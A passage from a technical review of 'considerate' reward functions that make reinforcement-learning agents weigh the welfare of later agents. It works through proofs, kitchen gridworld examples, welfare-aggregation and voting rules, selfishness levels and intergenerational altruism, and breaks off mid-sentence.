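Without discounting, the future task reward of Krakovna and colleagues is a particular case of the expected-return version. To prove it, set γ = 1. The future task bonus is then zero before the terminal state, because its factor there is 1 − γ, and both rewards equal r₁ if α₁ = 1. At the terminal state, the future task reward adds β · Σᵢ F(i) · Vᵢ*(s′), where F(i) is the probability of task i and Vᵢ* is the acting agent's own optimal value function for it. The expected-return version adds α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′). Let α₂ = β, let the designer's set of value functions consist of the functions Vᵢ*, and give each function the combined probability of all the tasks that share it:

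P(V) = Σ F(i), over the tasks i for which Vᵢ* = V

Each task belongs to exactly one such group, so the sum of P(V) · V(s′) over the groups equals the sum of F(i) · Vᵢ*(s′) over the tasks. The two rewards are then equal at every step. If the environment is also deterministic, the same substitution turns the no-credit version into Krakovna and colleagues' filtered reward, with the starting state as the baseline.

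The result is narrower than it seems, because Krakovna and colleagues define their reward only for γ below 1. At γ = 1, their Vᵢ* becomes the probability of ever reaching the goal, because γᴺ is then 1 for any finite number of steps N. In *Symbolic Plans as High-Level Instructions for Reinforcement Learning*, Illanes, Yan and colleagues (2020) prove the matching result for a single task. They show that an agent that gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, with no discounting and no step costs, maximizes its probability of reaching the goal and is indifferent to how long it takes. In this case, a shelf that takes ten extra steps to reach is as good as one within arm's length. When γ is below 1, the two rewards differ because Krakovna and colleagues give part of the bonus at every step, while Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues give none until the end.

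### Will the agent ever finish?

In a kitchen where every step gives a reward of −1, all returns are negative, so the next cook's return of −6 acts as a penalty on the acting agent. The agent receives this penalty only when it finishes, so it could avoid the penalty by never finishing. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that the agent won't do this under certain conditions, adapting an argument from Illanes and colleagues.

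**Proposition 1.** Suppose that γ = 1, that r₁ is negative at every step, and that some policy reaches a terminal state with probability 1 from every state. Then every optimal policy under the expected-return version also reaches a terminal state with probability 1.

**Proof.** Suppose that an optimal policy doesn't terminate with probability 1. Then, from some state, it has a positive probability of running forever. There are finitely many states and actions, so every step lowers the return by at least some fixed positive amount, and an endless run has a return of −∞. The policy's expected return from that state is therefore also −∞. A policy that terminates with probability 1 takes a finite number of steps on average and then receives a finite bonus or penalty, so its expected return is finite. This contradicts the first policy's optimality.

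The proof assumes only that the last reward is finite, not how it is calculated, so it also works for the worst-case and no-credit versions. It does require α₁ to be above zero, which Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues do not state. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions* (Bertsekas and Yu, 2013) gives a minimal example in which an agent can either stay where it is, with a penalty of a each time, or finish with a penalty of b. If a is positive, it should finish, whatever b is. If a is zero and b is positive, it should stay forever. An agent with α₁ = 0 gives no weight to its own step penalties, so it is in the second situation and wanders around the kitchen indefinitely, which keeps the next cook from getting in.

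The condition that every step be costly is stronger than necessary. *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* replaces it with the condition that every policy that might never finish has an infinite cost from at least one starting state. For example, the agent could earn a positive reward for tasting the soup, as long as it can't keep tasting forever without a net loss.

A more serious problem is that later agents' values may be infinite. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues define value functions as real-valued, which rules out infinite losses by definition. But a cook who can't complete a meal and gets a reward of −1 per step forever has a value of −∞, and their results include several next cooks for whom the task became impossible. Terminal states with a value of −∞ do no harm if the agent can be sure of reaching a better one. For example, an agent that can shut the fridge gets a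 finite return by doing so. If the food had already spoiled when the agent arrived, though, every terminal state would have a value of −∞, and finishing would be no better than wandering about. The same happens if the designer's list of possible value functions includes just one that is −∞ in every terminal state, since any positive probability multiplied by −∞ is −∞.

The designer can avoid this by capping the loss. In a test with simultaneous agents in the 2021 preprint, an agent gets −100 if it can't do its task because another has left with the only key. The proposition holds again with a cap, but to set its size the designer must judge how bad it is to ruin someone's meal, and that choice affects how much the acting agent will do to prevent it. The version based on skills doesn't need a cap, because its bonus always lies between 0 and α₂.

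The agent can also exploit a time limit. Illanes and colleagues warn that an agent with only negative rewards may prefer not to reach its goal if the task has a fixed horizon. Suppose the training program stops each attempt after 100 steps and doesn't treat the timeout as a terminal state. An agent that puts the salt back gets −6 − 6α₂, while one that continues until the timeout gets −100. Continuing until the timeout has the higher return once α₂ exceeds about 15.7.

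Discounting has the same effect without any time limit. If each step costs 1 and γ is below 1, an endless run costs only 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is finite, so the proof fails. Suppose that the agent can finish with its next step, and that the next cook will then lose L. Compare finishing now with waiting for one step first:

- Finishing now gives −1 − γα₂L.
- Waiting for one step gives −1 − γ − γ²α₂L.

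Waiting is better if

(1 − γ) · α₂ · L > 1

At the following step the agent faces the same choice, so it waits again and never finishes. With L = 6, this happens once α₂ exceeds 16.7 if γ = 0.99, or 1.7 if γ = 0.9. The agent is most likely to keep the next cook out when it cares a lot and the cook has much to lose, because each step of delay further discounts the cook's loss. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that their reward can create an incentive never to finish, and they used γ = 1 in the preprint's experiments.

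The part of the bonus that Krakovna and colleagues give at every step would solve this problem. Suppose the acting agent receives a penalty of α₂L when it finishes and (1 − γ)α₂L for each step it spends in an equally bad state. The total discounted penalty for waiting forever is then (1 − γ)α₂L · (1 + γ + γ² + …) = α₂L, the same as for finishing, and the agent's own step penalties make finishing better. In effect, the agent now takes into account a probability of 1 − γ at each step that the next cook walks in. The reward for simultaneous agents can also solve the problem, if the next cook's time at the door counts as a loss.

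### Where the value functions could come from

In most of their experiments, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues trained the later agents first and gave their learned value functions to the acting agent. A person, such as a roommate, can't be trained this way. For real settings, they suggest in the preprint watching the environment over time, running simulations or asking many people.

An agent may be able to learn what people want from the state of their surroundings. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) observe in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. If Alice has been walking around a room for some time and the vase in the middle is still intact, she has probably been avoiding it. Their algorithm assumes that Alice usually picks actions with a high expected return but sometimes makes mistakes. For any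 candidate reward function, it adds up the probabilities of all the ways she could have produced the present state. It then searches for the reward function that makes this state most likely.

Unlike a general penalty on change, this method can recognize a side effect that people want. In one test, a toy train needed a battery from a limited supply, and one battery had already been used. The algorithm inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, so the robot gave it the remaining battery. An agent with relative reachability treated using the battery as damage and let the train stop. But in another test, the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, so its survival gave no evidence of her preferences, and the robot broke it.

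Shah and colleagues had to assume that the robot knew how the environment works and which features of it might matter. Their main algorithm also produces a single best estimate, while the considerate reward requires a probability distribution. They did derive a version that samples from a distribution, but found it noisy and slow. A reward function describes what Alice wants but not what she can do, so the agent would also have to know her height. It would also have to assume that the people who arranged the kitchen will use it next.

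An agent that can watch people make choices has more evidence about what they value. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) recovers people's values from their decisions in economic games, with calibrated uncertainty, as P(V) requires. But dividing up payoffs in a game is very different from cooking, and the method has not yet been shown to work on choices that unfold over many steps.

The agent can also reuse its own Q-function with the roles reversed, which takes less computation. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) adds the value the agent would expect in the other player's place, and describes the sum as a crude approximation of the two players' joint welfare. The method requires both players to have the same available actions, so it would not stop a tall agent from putting the salt on a shelf that a shorter agent can't reach.

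### When the guesses are wrong

The salt example shows how an error in the distribution can do harm. Let p be the probability that the next cook looks on the shelf. Putting the salt back saves that cook three steps but adds four for a cook who looks on the counter, so the average saving is 3p − 4(1 − p) = 7p − 4 steps, which is positive only if p is above 4/7.

Suppose the designer believes p is 0.9 when it is really 0.4. By the designer's estimate, putting the salt back saves the next cook 2.3 steps on average, so the agent does it once α₂ exceeds 0.43. In fact, putting the salt back costs the next cook 1.2 steps on average, and the agent uses a step of its own to do it. Others would have been better off if the agent had ignored them.

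The worst-case version avoids this mistake because it ignores the probabilities, but it depends heavily on which guesses are on the list. A far-fetched value function with a probability of one in a million can determine what the agent does, and a person the designer forgot gets no protection. As a safeguard, the preprint proposes testing the finished policy in simulations that vary the environment. This would expose an error only if the simulated cooks differed from the ones the designer had in mind when training the agent.

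### When later agents change their behavior

Even an accurate value function goes out of date when people change their habits. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm in symbolic planning, where a program uses an explicit model to search for a sequence of actions. A plan has a goal side effect if it leaves another agent with no way to reach a goal that the agent could reach before. It has a policy side effect if the other agent's usual way of reaching the goal no longer works. Every goal side effect is also a policy side effect for anyone whose usual way worked before, but after a policy side effect, someone who can make a new plan may still reach the goal.

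In their example, a robot truck leaks oil on its way to a factory, and animals can't enter the oily squares. The truck can clean at most three squares. If it cleans the right ones, a raccoon can still get to a fountain, though not by its usual path. Whether this counts as harm depends on how easily raccoons change their routes.

Klassen and colleagues minimize the total weight of the goals the acting agent puts out of reach. If each weight is the probability that the next agent will have that goal, the best plan is the one most likely to leave the next agent's goal achievable. To find it, the planner completes the acting agent's task, saves a copy of the resulting state, and tries to reach each of the other agents' goals from that copy. It incurs a penalty for every goal it gives up on. In the truck example, ordinary planning took half a second and put all three of the animals' goals out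 of reach. The considerate plan put only one out of reach, but took 38 seconds to find.

Replanning after a single change is a limited form of adaptation. People who share a kitchen with the same machine every day will get used to it, and their new habits will change what is considerate. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) models this by letting the environment's rewards and transition probabilities depend on the learner's policy. A policy is stable if it is the best response to the environment it produces. A stable policy needn't be optimal, because another policy might do better once the environment had adjusted to that other policy.

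To illustrate the difference with the fridge, suppose that shutting it costs the acting agent 1 and that α₂ = 0.5. If later cooks trust the agent and never check the fridge, an open door costs them 10 in spoiled food, so the agent shuts it. If they have learned to check, each check costs them 2, and shutting an open door costs them 1 more. The agent then gets −1.5 for leaving the fridge open and −2 for shutting it, so it leaves it open, and the cooks are right to keep checking. Both arrangements are stable, but the one with trusting cooks is better for the cooks and for the agent, which gets −1 instead of −1.5.

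If a designer measures value functions in a kitchen where earlier machines were careless, the cooks will already be in the habit of checking the fridge. That habit makes an open door seem like a minor nuisance, so an agent with this coefficient will learn to leave it open. The value functions would be accurate, but the agent would still be inconsiderate by the standard of a kitchen where machines closed the door and cooks didn't have to check.

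The obvious remedy is to retrain the agent whenever people have adjusted to it. Mandal and colleagues prove that this converges to a stable policy if the environment responds smoothly and the training objective includes a large enough penalty for concentrating on a few states and actions. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that without limits on how strongly the environment responds, there may be no stable policy that picks a definite action in every state, so retraining may have none to settle on. A stable policy also isn't necessarily optimal. In the fridge example, retraining from the careless arrangement would change nothing. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) raises the same problem with earlier methods and seeks an algorithm that reaches the optimal policy instead.

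Mandal and colleagues' guarantee is also hard to combine with Proposition 1, which holds only at γ = 1. The guarantee requires a penalty that grows with the fourth power of 1/(1 − γ), so the penalty becomes infinite at that value. A designer who wants an agent that both finishes its task and keeps up with people's habits would have to discount, and then make the agent's reward depend on the next cook's expected return at every step.

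## Theory: how much weight, and whose welfare

The considerate reward works with any caring coefficients, so a designer who uses it still has to decide how much weight to give a stranger's step relative to one of the agent's own.

### What the agent might owe to later users

One possible position is that the agent owes later cooks nothing beyond its task, which makes α₂ zero. A designer who wants the agent to do no harm, but not to do extra work for others, can use the version of the reward that gives no credit for improvements. The agent then puts back the salt it took down but doesn't empty a dishwasher that somebody else filled. A more generous designer might want the agent to help when helping takes little effort. The expected-return version does this with a coefficient well below 1. At α₂ = 0.1, the agent takes an extra step if that saves the next cook more than ten steps. The most demanding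 position is that the agent should maximise total welfare, including its own reward. Every coefficient is then 1, and the agent takes an extra step whenever that saves the others more than one step in total.

An agent meant to help others only when it takes few steps can end up spending many, because the coefficient sets an exchange rate between its steps and theirs but doesn't limit the total. If a hundred people will use the kitchen and each would save one step, an agent that gives each of them a coefficient of 0.1 will spend up to ten steps on them. A designer who wants a limit has to add one separately.

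In their 2024 restatement of *Be Considerate*, Alamdari and colleagues take a position close to the most demanding one. They hold that a well-aligned agent should pursue its goals in a way that helps to maximise collective welfare. It should also try to protect other agents' agency where their welfare depends on reaching their own goals. It doesn't have to adopt their preferences or follow their conventions, though both may be useful. As in 2022, Alamdari and colleagues assume this position, and they don't say how much of its own goal the agent should give up. They also want the agent to protect agency "in service of" collective welfare, which gives little protection to a cook whose freedom to fry fish at midnight lowers the total. More care isn't always better by their standard. With a coefficient above 1 on others' welfare, an agent may give up more than others gain, and in one of the 2022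 experiments too much care lowered the average reward.

Someone who pays for a machine may object that its effort belongs to them. If a tenant rents a kitchen robot by the hour and it spends six minutes of that hour on strangers, it gives away time the tenant paid for. This is a strong objection to maximising total welfare, which counts the tenant as just one of the many people who will ever use the kitchen. It is much weaker against a duty to avoid harm, because paying for work doesn't give the customer a right to harm others with it, for example by having a plumber flood the flat below.

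Tenants may also benefit from considerate robots, since every tenant arrives in a kitchen that somebody else's robot has just left. But each tenant does best if all the other robots are considerate and their own isn't. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) includes the related point that self-interested agents may have no rational reason to adopt built-in rewards for cooperation. An appeal to the tenants' interests therefore needs a rule that binds all of them, such as a landlord's rule that only considerate robots are allowed.

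Another worry is that mistaken care does harm, as when the agent puts the salt away for a cook who wanted it on the counter. But ignoring later cooks is also a guess, because an agent with α₂ = 0 behaves as if it were certain that nothing it does matters to them. A low coefficient also leaves a margin for error. At 0.1, the agent could overestimate the benefit of its help tenfold before the help took more effort than it was worth. This margin doesn't help if the agent mistakes a harm for a benefit. If it rearranges the spice rack to help people but really confuses them, a low coefficient only makes it less willing to go to the trouble. The no-credit version prevents this mistake because it gives no reward for supposed improvements. Avoiding harm is therefore the easiest position to defend for an agent that knows little about who comes next, with help that takes little effort added where the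 evidence about later users is good.

### Adding up several people's welfare

When several people will use the kitchen, the agent also needs a rule for trading one person's steps against another's. Suppose that three cooks are sure to come and that the agent can leave a heavy pan in any of three places:

| Pan left | Cook A | Cook B | Cook C | Sum | Lowest | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the stove | −2 | −2 | −11 | −15 | −11 | −12.5 |
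| On the table | −5 | −5 | −8 | −18 | −8 | −11.75 |
| By the door | −7 | −7 | −7 | −21 | −7 | −12.25 |

The stove gives the highest sum. The door is best under a rule based only on the worst-off cook, although moving the pan there from the table adds two steps each for A and B and saves C only one. The last column uses a generalised Gini rule, which formalises Alamdari and colleagues' suggestion to give lower returns larger weights. With weights of 1, ½ and ¼, from the lowest return to the highest, the table is best. Equal weights would turn the rule into the sum, and weights of 1, 0 and 0 would turn it into the worst-off rule. The weights therefore express how much total welfare the designer would give up for whoever does worst.

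All three rules compare one person's rewards with another's, but those rewards have no common unit. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues call this a classic philosophical problem and doubt that designers can easily solve it by adjusting the coefficients. For example, putting the salt back saves the shelf cook three steps but adds four for the counter cook. If both cooks are sure to come and every coefficient is 1, the agent leaves the salt out. Now suppose the counter cook's reward function gives −¼ per step instead of −1. The counter cook would behave the same way, but their loss shrinks to 1, the two cooks together gain 2, and the agent takes an extra step to put the salt back.

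Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, explain what this means for agents that learn what people want by watching them. Doubling someone's rewards never changes that person's best policy, so even perfect observation of the policy can't reveal the right scale. The worst-off and Gini rules are even more vulnerable, because they depend on who is worse off than whom. If the designer subtracts 10 from all of one cook's returns, the same place for the pan still gives the highest sum, but that cook may now be the worst off wherever the pan goes.

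A designer could rescale each agent's returns to run from 0 to 1. This gives a cook who slightly prefers the salt on the left as much influence as a cook for whom traces of peanut are dangerous.

### Voting over policies

Alamdari and colleagues avoid the numbers altogether and use only each person's ranking of the agent's possible policies. There are far too many policies to list, so they represent each one as a point. Its coordinates are the fractions of time that the agent spends taking each action in each state. Together the points fill a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat sides. A person's return from a policy is the sum of these fractions multiplied by that person's rewards. The policies that give person i a return of at most v therefore lie on one side of a flat cut, and the rank of a policy with return v is the share of the volume on that side:

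Fᵢ(v) = vol{ x : ⟨x, Rᵢ⟩ ≤ v } / vol(all policies)

A policy's rank for a person is the probability that the person likes it at least as much as a policy drawn at random. Rescaling the person's rewards changes the values of the policies but not their order, so the ranks stay the same.

Ordinary voting rules then apply. The Borda count picks the policy with the highest total rank. Approval voting picks the policy that the most people place in some top fraction of their ranking, such as the top tenth. The proportional veto core lets any group of x% of the people block x% of the policies. The max-quantile rule picks the policy whose lowest rank from any person is highest.

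Suppose that the only question is where to put the salt, and that a policy is the probability p, from 0 to 1, of putting it on the shelf. A shelf cook, who wants the salt on the shelf, ranks policy p above a share p of the others. A counter cook, who wants it on the counter, ranks it above a share 1 − p. The max-quantile rule picks p = ½, so the agent tosses a coin, no matter how many cooks of each kind there are or how many steps they stand to lose. With two shelf cooks and one counter cook, the Borda total is 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p, which is largest at p = 1, so under that rule the salt always goes on the shelf.

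However much people disagree, there is a policy that each of them ranks above at least 1/e (about 37%) of the alternatives. The policy at the polytope's centre of gravity meets this bound because any flat cut through that point leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side. This is only a guaranteed minimum. The central policy doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, and the max-quantile rule often finds a much better policy.

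The researchers tested the rules on an agent that can inspect one of five warehouses at a time, each of which may develop a problem. In one version, five people each cared about a different warehouse, with penalties on randomly chosen scales. The researchers measured inequality between the people's normalised returns on an index where 0 means perfect equality. It was 0.44 when the agent maximised the sum, 0.29 when it put the worst-off person first, and about 0.02 with the Borda and max-quantile rules. When maximising the sum, the agent almost ignored one person. But the random scales didn't reflect who had more at stake, so the test favoured rules that ignore scale. If the larger penalties had stood for real suffering, some of the inequality would have been justified.

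Computation is another limit. Finding the policy that the most people rank first is hard even to approximate in general, although practical solvers took under ten minutes on the warehouses, which had 243 states and ten people. Alamdari and colleagues say that going beyond thousands of people, states or actions will need better algorithms. They also expect that people could sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences, as in ordinary elections.

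Voting removes the arbitrary choice of a scale for the rewards, but it makes the result depend on another arbitrary choice, how the designer lists the agent's actions. Suppose the agent can put the salt on the shelf with either hand, and the designer lists these as two actions. The policies now fill a triangle. The shelf cook's rank becomes p² and the counter cook's becomes 1 − p², so the max-quantile rule puts the salt on the shelf 71% of the time instead of 50%, although nothing has changed for either cook.

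### The least care that makes cooperation stable

Game theory offers a way to calculate how much care a situation requires. In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, Apt and Schäfer (2011) add α times the total welfare to every player's payoff. They define the selfishness level as the smallest α at which a best joint outcome becomes a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

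Suppose that two students swap kitchens for an evening. A student who leaves the salt out gains 1, and a student who puts it back gives the other 3. (Willis and colleagues use these payoffs in their 2023 paper.) The first number in each cell is the first student's payoff:

| | Second puts it back | Second leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| First puts it back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| First leaves it out | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

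This is a prisoner's dilemma, so self-interested students both leave the salt out and each get 1 instead of 3. With the extra term, a student whose counterpart puts the salt back gets 3 + 6α for doing the same and 4 + 4α for leaving it out, so putting it back is at least as good once α reaches ½. More generally, the level depends on the deviating player's gain divided by the loss in total welfare, which here is 1/(6 − 4) = ½.

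Willis and colleagues measure the same thing with a contract. Each player keeps a share s of its own reward and gives the rest to the others, and the self-interest level is the largest share that players can keep while cooperation remains best for everyone. If the second student puts the salt back, the first gets 3 for doing the same and 4s for leaving it out, so s can be at most ¾. The limit is the same if the second student leaves it out. Under both measures, the other student's points count a third as much as one's own. With α = ½ the weights are 0.5 for the other's payoff and 1.5 for one's own, and with s = ¾ they are ¼ and ¾. The acting agent also put the salt back for a single later cook when its coefficient was above one third.

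How much an agent must care about others depends on how the benefits of cooperating are shared. If a player who cooperates loses 1 and each of the other players gains 3, the selfishness level falls from ½ with two players to ⅛ with four, because one sacrifice helps more people. If players instead pay into a fund that doubles the money and divides it equally, the selfishness level rises with the number of players, because each contributor gets back less of what they put in.

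For one standard model of a shared resource, the selfishness level is infinite. The group does best when the players together take half of the resource. If one player then takes a small extra amount ε, total welfare falls by only ε², but that player gains an amount roughly proportional to ε. No finite α therefore stops a player from taking slightly too much. The excess can be small, though. With two players and α = 9, a player who expects the other to take exactly a fair share will take only 5% more than a fair share.

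In games with many steps, the payoffs don't fit in a small table. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimated the level by training agents instead. In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples that grow back more slowly as a patch empties, and not at all once it is bare. The researchers first trained self-interested agents, which stripped the patches, and then lowered the share of reward that each agent kept. The group's total reward rose from 295 at a share of 0.33 to 540 at 0.29, and lower shares did not raise it further. At 0.29, each agent weighs each of the other six agents' rewards about 0.4 times as much as its own. In Clean Up, where somebody has to clear a river before apples will grow, that weight was about 0.5. A third game, about mushrooms, turned out not to be a dilemma, and sharing rewards made the group do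 slightly worse.

These estimates come from five training runs per game and a coarse list of shares. One agent alone in Commons Harvest also collected more than seven cooperating agents combined, so the levels describe what this learning method needs to reach its own best result, which may be well short of the true optimum.

The threshold calculation still works when later agents can't respond. Leaving the salt out gains the acting agent 1 and lowers the total by 2 whether or not anyone can retaliate. Apt and Schäfer give an example in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop a game or let the pot grow. If both always continue, they end with 6 and 5, but self-interested players stop at once and get 1 and 0. The player with the last turn would get 6 instead of 5 by stopping, which would reduce the total from 11 to 10. This last choice sets the game's threshold at α = 1, even though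 no one can respond to it.

The players' reasons to accept the extra weight don't apply in a one-way sequence. In the kitchen swap, both students go from 1 to 3 if they agree to share rewards, so each has a selfish reason to do so. The first cook in a one-way sequence only gives up reward, and can't make the binding agreement that Willis and colleagues require. A designer can use these levels to see how large an acting agent's coefficient has to be, but they don't explain why anyone would choose it. They don't solve the problem of scale either. Willis and colleagues assume a common currency, and Apt and Schäfer's level stays the same if everyone's payoffs double, but can change if only one player's do.

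A rota would give the cooks a reason to sign again. If three cooks take turns in a circle and each affects only the next, each can keep ¾ of its reward by giving the other quarter to the cook before it. If the contract had to split the gift equally between the other two cooks, each cook could keep only ⅗ of its reward.

### Long chains of successors

Most sequences of users don't come back round to the first one. Phelps and Pollak (1968), in *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth*, studied generations that each decide how much to save, and that care about later generations less than about themselves. In a formula from *Perfect and total altruism* (2008), generation t maximises, up to a constant factor,

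f₀ + δ ( λf₁ + λ²f₂ + λ³f₃ + … )

where f₀ is its own welfare and f₁, f₂ and so on are the welfare of the generations after it. With δ = ½ and λ = 0.9, the weights are 1, 0.45, 0.405 and 0.365. They drop sharply between a generation and its children and only slowly after that. Phelps and Pollak used the term "perfect altruism" for δ = 1, where the weights are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. Such a generation still favours itself, but only to the degree that it favours its children over its grandchildren.

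When δ is below 1, each generation wants the next to be more generous to later generations than the next will choose to be. In the example, the first generation gives the third 0.9 times the weight it gives the second, but the second gives the third only 0.45 times the weight it gives itself.

This can leave everyone worse off, as a chain of cooks with no last member shows. Each cook can spend one step scrubbing a pan, which saves the next cook two. With these weights, a cook values the next cook's saving at 2 × 0.45 = 0.9, which is less than the step it costs, so nobody scrubs. If everybody scrubbed, the first cook would lose 1 and every later cook would gain 1 overall. Counting its concern for the others, the first cook would be better off by −1 + ½(0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 3.5, and each later cook by 5.5. By its own standards, every cook prefers a world in which all of them scrub. But none can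 bind the next, and scrubbing alone isn't worth it. (If the cooks cared only about their own steps, the first would be right to object.)

A manufacturer whose program runs in every robot that uses the kitchen can solve this problem, because it chooses for the whole chain at once. All the robots will scrub if their coefficient on the next user is above ½. If a different owner sets each robot's coefficient, the owners face the same problem as the cooks.

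A designer could also create falling weights by accident. Suppose each robot has a coefficient of ½ on the next one's return, and this return includes the next robot's own bonus for being considerate. The weights along the chain are then ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. A slow leak that ruins the floor for the tenth later user counts about a thousandth as much as the same damage to the robot's own task. Setting a separate coefficient for each later user avoids this, but the designer must then estimate each user's goals.

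Even when each generation cares enough to give something to the next, the result may fall short of what a planner would choose. *Intergenerational Altruism and Social Welfare* (Bernheim, 1987) shows that, under fairly weak conditions, the outcome among families linked by altruism never maximises social welfare unless the planner cares about only one generation. One explanation is that a planner who cares about both parents and children counts the children twice, once through their parents' concern and once in their own right, while the parents' decisions include only their own concern. Likewise, if a designer sets the coefficients to match how much present users care about future ones, later users will get less than they would from a designer who also counts them for their own sake.

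### Negative weights

The formula allows negative coefficients. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that someone could set them so that the agent deliberately reduces other people's wellbeing or agency. If hiding the salt takes the agent two steps and adds ten steps to the next cook's work, the agent hides it when α₂ is below −0.2. Accurate value functions make such an agent more dangerous, since it can use them to identify exactly what each person depends on. If each person has a separate coefficient, the agent can also be set to help everyone except one person.

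Some choices of scoring make the reversal worse. With a negative coefficient, the worst-case version rewards the agent for lowering whichever value is already lowest. If a cook who can never finish a meal has a value of −∞, the agent gets an infinite bonus for making the meal impossible, and it will give up any finite amount of its own reward to do so. A cap on losses limits this bonus, which is another reason to have one.

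A ban on negative weights would also exclude some ordinary uses. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues give the example of a deer that eats the vegetables in a garden. An agent that puts a negative weight on the deer's ability to eat them may build a fence, and few gardeners would consider that a misuse.

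## Gridworld experiments in which the later agents' values are known

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested the considerate reward in gridworlds, small maps on which an agent moves one square at a time. In most of the tests, the acting agent had the later agents' learned value functions, so it knew exactly how well each terminal state would serve them. The gridworlds were deterministic, an ordinary step gave a reward of −1, and γ and α₁ were both 1. The researchers ran each experiment ten times.

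### Four scenarios in a kitchen

In the kitchen test, one agent collects ingredients and prepares a meal, and then another agent uses the same kitchen. The researchers compared the plain task reward, the considerate reward with α₂ = 1, and a stand-in reward based on the future task reward of Krakovna and colleagues. The stand-in uses the return the acting agent would expect if it did the next agent's task itself.

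Each cell gives the extra steps taken by the acting agent and then by the next agent, compared with doing the task from the starting state without considering anyone else. An ∞ means the next agent couldn't do its task.

| Reward | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own task only | 0, ∞ | 0, ∞ | 0, ∞ | 0, 0 |
| Stand-in | 1, 0 | 1, ∞ | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| Considerate | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

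The Salad experiment uses the open fridge example. The two cooks have the same abilities, so the agent spends one step shutting the fridge under both rewards.

The stand-in fails completely in the Peanut scenario. Preparing the food contaminates the kitchen. Cleaning it takes one step and is enough for a cook without allergies, but a cook with allergies needs it disinfected, which takes two steps. The acting agent has no allergies, so the stand-in reward is the same for a clean kitchen as for a disinfected one, and the second step gains nothing. The next cook has allergies and can't use a kitchen that is only clean. The stand-in agent therefore did worse than the agent that ignored everyone, because it used a step cleaning and the next cook still got no meal. Only the considerate agent disinfected the kitchen.

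In Salt, the next cook can't finish unless the salt is back on a shelf. Both the stand-in agent and the considerate agent put it back in one step, but the tall stand-in agent chose the top shelf, so the shorter cook needed an extra step. The considerate agent avoided this by choosing the lower shelf.

In Cookies, the acting agent can help the next agent rather than harm it. The next agent has to turn on the oven and wait for it to heat, which takes two steps. If the acting agent spends one step turning on the oven before leaving, it saves the next agent those two steps.

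The scenarios are little help in deciding how large the caring coefficient should be. An impossible meal counts as an infinite loss, so any positive α₂ would have produced the considerate behavior in Salad, Peanut and Salt. In Cookies, the agent needs α₂ above ½ to behave considerately. The bottom two rows of the table use the same coefficient but different value functions.

The comparison also favors the considerate agent because its reward contains the same value function that determines the next cook's score. The stand-in lacks this information and also omits Krakovna and colleagues' baseline policy, which would have removed the credit for preheating the oven.

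A harder version of Peanut would make the acting agent guess about the allergy. Suppose a ruined meal counts as a loss of 100 and α₂ = 1. The second step of disinfecting is then worthwhile if the agent assigns an allergy a probability above 1%. The agent will probably be considerate if its designer has thought of allergies at all. Otherwise it will assign them zero probability and only clean, as the stand-in agent did.

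### Raising the caring coefficient

The researchers studied the coefficient in Craft-World, a map inspired by the video game Minecraft. An agent enters through a door, collects wood and a hammer, and makes a box in a locked factory. There is one key and two places to store it. An agent can't leave until it has made its box, and if it takes the key with it, no later agent can make one. It can also carry an extra hammer and extra wood to the factory for the next agent. In the preprint, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues add a penalty of 12 for leaving the wood.

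The experiments varied α₂ from 0 to 7 in steps of 0.01, training the acting agent afresh each time. With α₂ = 0, the agent left with the key. With a small positive α₂, it returned the key on its way out, which reduced its own reward little or not at all and greatly increased the next agent's. At higher values it stored the key near the door where the next agent would enter, and eventually it carried the extra materials to the factory. Carrying them reduced the acting agent's reward by much more than it increased the next agent's, so the average reward of the two fell.

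Some of this pattern follows from the mathematics and would appear on any map. Let U be the acting agent's return from its own task and W the next agent's return. Suppose that policy A is optimal with coefficient a, and policy B is optimal with a higher coefficient b. Then

U(A) + a·W(A) ≥ U(B) + a·W(B)

U(B) + b·W(B) ≥ U(A) + b·W(A)

Adding the two lines gives (b − a)(W(B) − W(A)) ≥ 0, so W(B) ≥ W(A). If a isn't negative, the first line then implies that U(B) ≤ U(A). So if the value function is right and the agent learns an optimal policy, caring more about the next agent never makes that agent worse off and never improves the acting agent's own return.

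An agent with α₂ = 1 maximizes the total, U + W. If an agent helps only when α₂ is above 1, as with carrying the wood, it must lose more by helping than the next agent gains. The experiment also shows that Q-learning finds these policies in practice, and that they include recognizable acts such as returning a key.

### Two agents and one key

The preprint also has a version of Craft-World in which both agents work at the same time. They start at the same door and both need the key. The other agent follows a fixed, hand-coded policy. It takes the key if it can, then gets the hammer and the wood, and waits by the storage place near the exit if the key is missing. If the acting agent leaves with the key, the other agent can't make its box and gets −100 on top of its step penalties.

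| α₂ | Acting agent's behavior | Acting agent | Other agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 1/90 to 1 | Returns the key after using it | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The thresholds follow from the rewards in the table. The acting agent maximizes its own return plus α₂ times the other agent's, so it is indifferent between keeping the key and returning it when

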